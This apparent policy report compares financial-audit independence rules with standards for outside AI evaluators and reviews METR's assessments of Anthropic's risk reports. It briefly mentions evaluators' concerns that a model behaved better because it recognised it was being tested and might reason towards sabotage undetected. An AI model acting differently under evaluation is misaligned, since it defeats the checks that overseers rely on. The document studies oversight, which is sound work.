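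The specific restrictions match the five threats that accountants recognise fairly closely. To limit self-interest, members of the audit team, their spouses and their dependants may not own any shares in the client, and the fee may not depend on the result. To limit self-review, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed by Congress in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, bans auditors from selling services such as bookkeeping, valuation and financial system design to the companies they audit. It also bans some legal and expert services, which could make the auditor an advocate for the client.

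Several audit rules address familiarity between auditors and clients. The partner in charge of an audit must leave it after five years and stay away for another five. Someone who moves from the client to the audit firm may not help audit any period in which they worked for the client. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer, the firm generally cannot audit that company until a one-year cooling-off period has passed.

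Sarbanes–Oxley also makes it harder for managers to intimidate an auditor. A committee of the company's board appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, and executives act illegally if they coerce or mislead the auditor. Under a separate SEC rule, a listed company that drops its auditor must announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account.

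No specific rule bans friendship, but the general standard can cover it. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two close relationships that a checklist of shareholdings and employment would have missed. One partner had spent more than $100,000 on travel and entertainment with a client's finance chief and his family. Another was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

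The international accountants' code is less rigid in some places and stricter in others. It requires audit staff to tell their firm when they start negotiating for a job with a client, and to assess close friendships with the client's senior people. If a listed company supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, another accountant must review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign.

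Even under these rules, the company pays for its own audit, and firms do not always follow the rules. In 2020 the SEC kept the general standard but relaxed some details, for example by shortening the period for which auditors of newly listed US companies must prove their independence (Federal Register, 2020). TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) objects that the changes ignored evidence on whether firms were complying with the existing rules.

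### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

The closest equivalent for frontier AI is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025 and states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Staff from METR also contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The evaluators therefore wrote rules for themselves. They know where developers can interfere, but they would lose work if the rules were strict.

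Under AEF-1, developers can pay for an evaluation but cannot control the evaluator. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped develop the standard and has published how it applies the standard to its own work. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses whether they did, and refuses any funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls its analysis. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no right to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes material, it tells readers whether the removal affects its conclusions.

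The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, goes further for evaluators who work inside a company. Under its conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say, and developers should be able to redact findings only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and privacy. By comparison, METR gave Anthropic the right to redact any non-public information from its November assessment.

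The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements. This is meant to address shared assumptions, which most independence rules do not cover.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. Its definition of independence is unusually specific for an AI law. The table compares its rules for auditors with those of the SEC and Sarbanes–Oxley, the international code, and the Forum.

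| Subject | US audit rules | International code | AEF-1 and the Forum's letter | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ties | No job at the client | No job at the client | Disclose jobs with the developer or direct competitors; no control by the developer | No job with the employer or software vendor during the audit |
| Recent employment | No auditing a period spent at the client | Similar, for senior or influential staff | No specific question | No past role in using, developing or distributing the tool |
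| Family | Share ban covers spouses and dependants; parents, siblings and adult children may not hold key financial jobs at the client | Share ban covers spouses and dependants; assess other close relatives' ties | No question that would catch a sibling's shares | No rule |
| Equity | No direct stake of any size | No direct stake of any size | Disclose competitors' stakes in the evaluator; no ownership by frontier developers | No direct or material indirect stake during the audit |
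| Donors | No specific rule | No specific rule | Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, according to Bak-Coleman | No rule |
| Share of fees | No fixed ceiling | Extra review, then resignation, above 15% from a listed client | No pay that depends on findings | No ceiling |
| Other services | Long list of banned services | None that create a self-review threat at a listed client | No other significant business with the developer | No ban, except on work on the tool |
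| Rotation | Lead partner: five years on, five off | Lead partner at a listed client: seven years on, five off | Several evaluators, but no time limit in the letter | No rule |
| Future access | Board committee appoints the auditor; company must announce a dismissal | Firm must address threats of dismissal | Protection from retaliation | No rule |
| Penalties | Fines, bans and rejected audits | Depends on the country | None; voluntary | Up to $1,500 per violation, paid by the employer |

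### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's ties to industry in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed to the AEF-1 standard in response. Bak-Coleman (2026) then argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals use is about one page. About a third of its 39 references are to the Forum's own work, and almost none are to research on conflicts of interest outside AI.

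The standard's employment question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. As worded, someone who left the developer last week, just finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Bak-Coleman is right that the standard has no specific question about job offers, but an honest evaluator would surely disclose one under this requirement, and concealing one would arguably breach the standard. The requirement is weaker because it lets evaluators decide for themselves which conflicts are relevant.

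In one of Bak-Coleman's three examples, an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been in talks about a job there, but METR correctly answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman drew on METR's own disclosures, which suggests that an evaluator can report a tie the checklist misses. The accountants' code would have required the person to tell their employer when the negotiations began. The employer would then have had to assess the threat to independence and might have removed the person from the team.

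Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on how persuasive AI can be and contributed to the published safety report on GPT-4o. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health. This resembles self-review, although the two pieces of work covered different risks. A medical journal would normally expect the researcher to disclose the earlier work if it was recent enough.

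The third example is less clear. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. The SEC's rule bars former employees only from auditing periods when they were at the client. The METR report covered February and March 2026, and the employee appears to have left OpenAI in 2025, so the same rule for AI evaluators might have allowed the work. Readers would still benefit from knowing about the job, particularly if the employee had helped build systems that METR later examined.

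### Rivals, relatives and donors

AEF-1 prohibits a developer from having organisational or financial control over its evaluator, but that clause does not mention the developer's competitors. OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaching the clause, although the standard does require an evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI chose in November 2026 as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but the public announcements do not establish whether it still has the stake or has any control.

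The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a workable rule for ties to competitors. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion can join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Likewise, an evaluator partly owned by a rival of the company it is evaluating could share its technical findings but leave the overall safety verdict to others. The Forum's letter would bar frontier companies from owning or governing embedded evaluators. This may cover a rival that controls an evaluator, but probably not one that holds a small stake.

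Bak-Coleman uses a story about two doll siblings, Raggedy Ann and Raggedy Andy, to illustrate how family ties can compromise an evaluator's independence. They start an AI company together, then Andy gives his shares to Ann and leaves to set up an organisation that evaluates the company. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds Andy's organisation. During the evaluation, Ann offers Andy a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

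US audit rules would not cover everything in the story either. An auditor's sister may own up to 5% of a client's shares, as long as she does not control the client. Ann's job is the bigger problem, because the rules disqualify team members whose siblings have senior roles in the client's financial reporting. An equivalent rule for AI would cover relatives who run the company, train its models or lead its safety work. The accountants' code would also require Andy to report the job talks. Auditing has no close equivalent to the father's charity, since audit firms earn their income from fees.

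AI evaluators most need a rule of their own on donors. AEF-1's clause on control does not cover a foundation whose founder owns shares in a developer, because the foundation is not the developer. The Forum's letter does not mention donors. Evaluators could ask each major donor for the approximate value of any stake in a frontier developer and publish the answer. Donors with diversified funds may not know everything they own, but they would be unlikely to overlook a large private stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

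An evaluator may also soften a report for fear that the company will not invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and a disclosure standard probably can't, because every evaluator that hopes to work with the company again would have to disclose the same thing. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate over unflattering conclusions and calls for funding that continues if they do. But the letter includes no way to enforce this request, and a company can always give another reason for choosing someone else. As a partial remedy modeled on the SEC's rule on dismissals, developers could announce when they stop working with an evaluator, and the evaluator could respond publicly.

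The Forum says its list of conditions is incomplete and wants such conditions to become more standardised and enforceable. It does not appear to have published a reply to Bak-Coleman's second post.

### Europe, California and New York State

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against certain independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing their findings, if the evaluators follow the code's conditions. This promise addresses intimidation more directly than AEF-1's questions about conflicts do.

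The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already met the code's requirements, or if the company searched early for qualified independent evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that uses this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception recognises that experts are scarce, but it also means that stricter independence rules make it easier for a company to proceed without an outside evaluator, because fewer evaluators qualify.

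The code leaves much about independence open, with no ceiling on fees, no fixed waiting period after working for the company and no rotation requirement. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on the subject. The EU's Digital Services Act is already more precise about audits of large online platforms. An auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and no auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The EU could adapt these rules for AI.

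California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how much third-party evaluators were involved. A company can comply by disclosing that it used none. The law does not define independence, and its whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer but not outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

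Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended version takes effect in January 2027. It sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Both laws penalize companies for failing to publish required information or for misleading the public. Neither law fines a company for choosing an evaluator with close ties to it, as long as the company describes the arrangement truthfully.

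### New York City's bias audits

The rules for New York City's Local Law 144 do define an independent auditor, as someone who can exercise "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit, which is close to the SEC's general standard. They exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

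The exclusion for past use, perhaps unintentionally, covers prior exposure to the system. This makes sense for a hiring program that only a few companies use, but not for a popular chatbot, which almost every qualified evaluator has used. Yet an auditor who left the vendor the day before the audit could qualify if they had never worked on that tool. The vendor may also choose and pay the auditor.

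Few employers published an audit in the law's first months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, just under 5%. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers have considerable discretion to decide that their software isn't covered. The researchers therefore could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law.

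Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A $1,500 fine is small compared with the cost of an audit, though each day of use can count as a separate violation.

This record is weak evidence of whether the independence definition works, because few audits became public. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed auditors and other experts and concluded that the law had left too much unclear, including who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers had to settle these questions among themselves. Even a good definition would not have made employers commission audits. Any law for frontier AI would also need to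 specify which models need an evaluation and give someone a reason to check that it was done.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It commits them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that the controls work. The accord initially had no deadlines, but the White House announced several after a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

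A company that started looking for an auditor on the day of the announcement would have had 19 working days, one fewer than the public call lasts in the EU code's example. The signatories had known since September that they would need an auditor, and some already worked with outside evaluators. Even so, the deadline favours organisations that a company already has a relationship with.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality review. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from such requirements,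 but the objection is correct, because a developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls and still meet the deadline.

The job description also threatens the auditor's independence. The companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor who watches the models every day becomes part of the controls. If that auditor later reports on whether the controls work, they are reviewing their own performance. Under the SEC's rule, an auditor who takes on part of management's job is no longer independent. The companies could avoid this by having one organisation monitor the models and another assess the monitoring.

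The accord makes a board committee responsible for overseeing the assessors' findings. The arrangement would be closer to Sarbanes–Oxley if that committee also chose and paid the auditor, but the published deadlines do not require this.

### Bills before Congress

US policymakers have proposed several ways to make outside assessment compulsory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The centre, a civil liberties group and a member of the Forum, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, for example if a favourable report from a friendly evaluator shielded a company from lawsuits.

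"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

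Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their pay, and the developer could not replace them with more lenient ones. Existing ethics laws would also cover them. It is a crime for a federal employee to knowingly take part in a matter that affects the financial interests of their spouse, their minor child, or an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Someone in Andy's position could not evaluate the company while discussing Ann's offer.

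These laws do much less to limit familiarity. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. These inspectors also see the same colleagues every day, and the commission has normally limited them to seven years at one site. A similar law for frontier AI would need a shorter limit, because seven years would be a very long time in that field.

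Government could play a less direct role by funding or certifying evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would do both, so that developers would no longer choose and pay their own assessors. The paper overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they select. Government institutes also test models, although they usually need the developer's cooperation to do so before a release. A clearinghouse would resemble Gujarat's central payment pool, and might need similar random assignment and repeat checks to be as effective.

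### Would strict rules leave enough experts?

Evaluators often object that strict exclusions would leave too few people to do the work. The concern is reasonable in such a small field, but its seriousness depends on whether a rule excludes someone from all evaluations or only from those of one company.

Suppose there are 300 specialists, and each of four frontier developers recently employed a different 30 of them. A rule that barred these former employees from evaluating any frontier developer would exclude 120 people, or 40% of the field. A rule that barred them only from evaluating their own former employer would exclude 30 from each evaluation and leave 270 available. The actual loss could be larger in narrow subjects, since the few people who understand how one company trains its models may have learned it there. They could still explain the system to the evaluation team without having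 a say in the team's conclusions.

The SEC's older rules treated the investments of many people at an audit firm as the firm's own, including those of partners who had nothing to do with the client. In 2000, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* narrowed the restrictions, including the ban on owning shares in the client, to people who work on the audit or could influence it, and their close relatives. AI evaluators could adopt similar rules, and *Frontier AI Auditing* already proposes banning lead auditors from holding direct equity in the companies they audit.

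The objection is stronger against a strict limit on fees. An evaluation firm whose income came in equal fees from the six companies in the December agreement would get 16.7% from each. That is above the 15% at which the accountants' code starts to require extra checks, even though the firm could not spread its frontier work more evenly among the six. A fee limit would therefore push evaluators to take on other work or require a central source of funding. Larger non-profits with donors could meet the limit more easily, which would make the rules on donors more important.

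Rotation also has drawbacks, but they depend on the length of the term. METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute all began work in 2022 or later, so the SEC's five-year limit would have removed few people so far. A limit of one or two years would affect many more.

AEF-1 could require evaluators to disclose jobs and consulting in the past four years, current job talks, relatives at the company and donors' stakes, and still let everyone who did so take part. But readers often make too little allowance for a disclosed tie, so the most serious conflicts need more than disclosure. Banning evaluators who are negotiating a job with the developer would be effective and cause little disruption, because each ban would remove one person from one evaluation and end when the talks did.

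## Case reports: METR's assessments of Anthropic

Most rules for AI evaluators are voluntary, so much depends on how each evaluator and developer choose to work together. The best-documented case is METR's work on Anthropic. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, as well as tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

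METR ran its early, informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude mainly to develop methods that others could use. After some people mistook the tests for audits, METR explained that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight.

### A year of reviews

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Anthropic's first, a pilot from summer 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted version and an internal critique by an Anthropic team, sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and interviewed key employees. METR still had to accept many answers without verifying them, and thought its methods would not work against a developer that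 tried to manipulate the review.

Four of the five reviews followed a similar pattern. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but criticised the argument for it.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | A main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | The model might reason towards harmful ends without the tests revealing it |
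| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from harmful actions by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The model may have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, because of later evidence | Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026 | Low catastrophic risk from its July models | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

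The May review came closest to a rejection. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how much the model helped them. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field, indicated that the model could not do so.

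METR's March review of Opus 4.6 benefited from hindsight. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is a legitimate reason to think Opus 4.6 was safe, but it was not available when Anthropic released the model. A review this late can improve the next risk report, but it cannot inform the decision to release the model it examines.

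METR agreed with Anthropic in all four cases, but this is only weak evidence of bias. If the risk was low each time, and a strict evaluator would agree in 90% of such cases and a lenient one in 99%, four agreements are only about 1.5 times as likely from the lenient evaluator. That would raise a 50% prior probability that METR was lenient to about 59%. A model that was clearly too dangerous would provide a much better test, but nobody claims that any of these models was.

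### What changed between drafts

A developer that sees a draft can supply missing facts or correct mistakes, but it can also pressure the evaluator. Comparing drafts can help distinguish factual corrections from changes made under pressure, if readers know the reason for each change.

An earlier draft of the October 2025 review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the published review raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR discloses these totals in a footnote and says that some of the final issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared in the published review.

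METR attributes the fall to Anthropic revising its own report in response to many of the criticisms, so that they no longer applied, though the fall could also mean that METR softened its review. In one documented case, METR asked for a summary of redacted information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then added to its report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods.

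Readers cannot rule out pressure on the other issues from totals alone. They would need to know whether Anthropic fixed each problem, answered it with new evidence, or persuaded METR to drop it without doing either. Only the last would suggest undue influence, and even then METR might have realised its criticism was wrong.

METR's practice in 2026 was better. It published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one of the version dated 11 February and one of the version dated 3 March. It did the same for the report on automated research. In both cases it recommended that readers use the first review, which judged Anthropic's work as originally received, and it included an appendix on the differences. A company has less to gain from arguing about the second review if it knows the first will also be published.

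The second pair is the more useful test because the original verdict was so critical. Anthropic could correct its miscounted answer by editing the report, but it could not enlarge a survey it had already run, so a much kinder second verdict would need some explanation other than those edits. In the updated review, METR still lists the survey among the evidence the report relies on. METR also published its original criticism and recommended that version to readers, so the criticism remained visible after Anthropic responded.

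Paired reviews can show only what changed between the two versions. They would miss a criticism that an evaluator decided not to write down, or a question it never asked for fear of annoying the developer.

### The terms of access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said the aim was to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

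METR does not charge Anthropic for its assessments, though it accepts free tokens for using the company's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the tokens it received for its November assessment mostly for data analysis.

METR publishes its results, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the two reports that METR released on 5 November. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

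No law requires Anthropic to keep hosting METR. Ending the arrangement after a harsh report would do Anthropic some harm, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly promised to host embedded evaluators. But METR would lose access it cannot get elsewhere, so refusing Anthropic's money removes only a small part of its incentive to preserve the relationship.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

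In its longest investigation at Anthropic, METR examined whether AI was accelerating the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or some 28 person-weeks in total. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access. If that access began around the date of the announcement, it covered only about the last two weeks of the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment is therefore limited evidence of what embedded evaluators can achieve.

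METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgment to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which implies that it was not unanimous.

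The estimate rests partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks. Different ways of analysing the scores gave different results:

| Analysis | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
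| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The 1.4 lies outside the main confidence interval because that interval reflects chance variation but not the choice of method. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. An evaluator who preferred a dramatic or a reassuring answer could have defended a figure well above or below two without misreporting any data.

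METR also tentatively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

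News coverage dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omits that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which may be easier for AI to improve at than the messier work of a business or laboratory. The article also calls METR "an independent monitoring group", a description that METR's critics reject.

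### The dispute about a factor of two

METR's second report of 5 November reviewed Anthropic's August statements about automated research. In its public report, Anthropic had said AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI.

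METR also had access to a private version. Brinsa reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in it that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

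METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The numerical disagreement, between 1.97 and "just below two", is small. It matters because the threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, which a small difference in judgment can change, and Anthropic decided both the answer and its wording.

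This episode is good evidence that an evaluator's closeness to the developer is valuable, because someone who had seen only the public report could not have known that the private version was less certain. Anthropic let METR reveal the difference, although it could have redacted any non-public information. Readers still do not know whether Anthropic redacted anything more awkward.

The agreement between METR and Anthropic on a figure near two is weaker evidence than it looks, because their measures were related but not identical and METR used Anthropic's data and index. METR had also read Anthropic's estimate, which could have anchored its own. Even if it did, METR did not adopt Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high.

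METR staff had expectations of their own. In July, a month before the assessment began, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presented the estimate as a personal opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. Their disagreement makes it less likely that the organisation had settled on an answer in advance. It would be a better safeguard if every member of a team recorded an estimate before seeing the company's data, so that readers could see how much the evidence changed each member's view.

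### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative for its November conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

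This was a large change from October 2025, when Anthropic's redactions were relatively small and the company asked METR to comment on their scope, justification and importance. METR found that the redactions reasonably balanced commercial secrecy against the public interest, and that few of them mattered to its assessment. For the May 2026 review, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions, although its report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not judge whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate. Over the year, METR gained access to more information, but readers could check less of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

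Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to competitors, and publishing them could make AI development harder to slow down. But readers lose the same information whether or not a redaction is justified.

Redaction does more harm when the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that Anthropic's pace has doubled. The public evidence is twice as likely if the pace has doubled as if it has not, and METR judges the redacted evidence to be six times as likely. A reader who trusts METR completely multiplies the two, reaches odds of 12 to 1, and is 92% confident. A reader who gives METR's interpretation no weight stays at 2 to 1, or 67%. The 25-point difference comes entirely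 from how much each reader trusts METR. Redaction therefore makes the appearance of independence more important, because readers cannot compare METR's interpretation with their own.

In September, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because companies do not make structured, standard claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. Better standards will have to come from open argument about the evidence, which is difficult if only the company and a few evaluators can see it. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether another team reads the hidden evidence the same way. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes a time limit on redactions, which would also help because much of the information would lose its commercial value within a year or two.

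### The case against METR's independence

The most forceful critic of the arrangement is Gyges, who wrote in September 2026, shortly after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while Anthropic can take away any power METR has. This criticism is correct, and it would apply to any evaluator that a company invited in.

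The complaint about social ties is more specific to METR, which has disclosed friendships and a shared workplace with some AI company employees. Gyges says that ties such as living with or dating the people they audit would disqualify financial auditors. METR does not specify whether any of its ties are that close. The objection would be much stronger if someone with a close tie to Anthropic had led one of the assessments than if the tie belonged to a colleague who had no part in them.

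Gyges also examines METR's funding, and says that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR emerged, and several prominent METR employees used to have senior roles there. METR later received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

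The RAND money equals about a seventh of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably survive without it. This does not answer the broader objection, since other donors may also have stakes in AI companies. It is also unclear which conclusions such donors would push for. An investor might want Anthropic to look safe, but a donor to an organisation that warns about loss of control may also want to hear that the danger is serious.

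Gyges estimates that METR's free tokens would be worth many millions of dollars if METR sold them, but accepts that it never would. The resale value overstates what METR gains, though the tokens do save it money. METR might be able to afford at least some of them with its present funding, and paying for them would remove one objection.

METR's small size limits what it can discover even if it is completely impartial, because a small team has to rely on the company to tell it where to look. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees and doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluations. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website, so Gyges may be underestimating its capacity, but it is still far smaller than Anthropic, which employs thousands of people.

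One assessor's job talks with Anthropic also matter more because the November team was small, so each member could considerably affect the conclusions.

Gyges also accuses Amodei of trying to sabotage real oversight, but the evidence does not establish that motive. Amodei may have chosen the evaluator that knew Anthropic's systems best, which is also the one most likely to be affected by familiarity.

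### METR's policy and its own admissions

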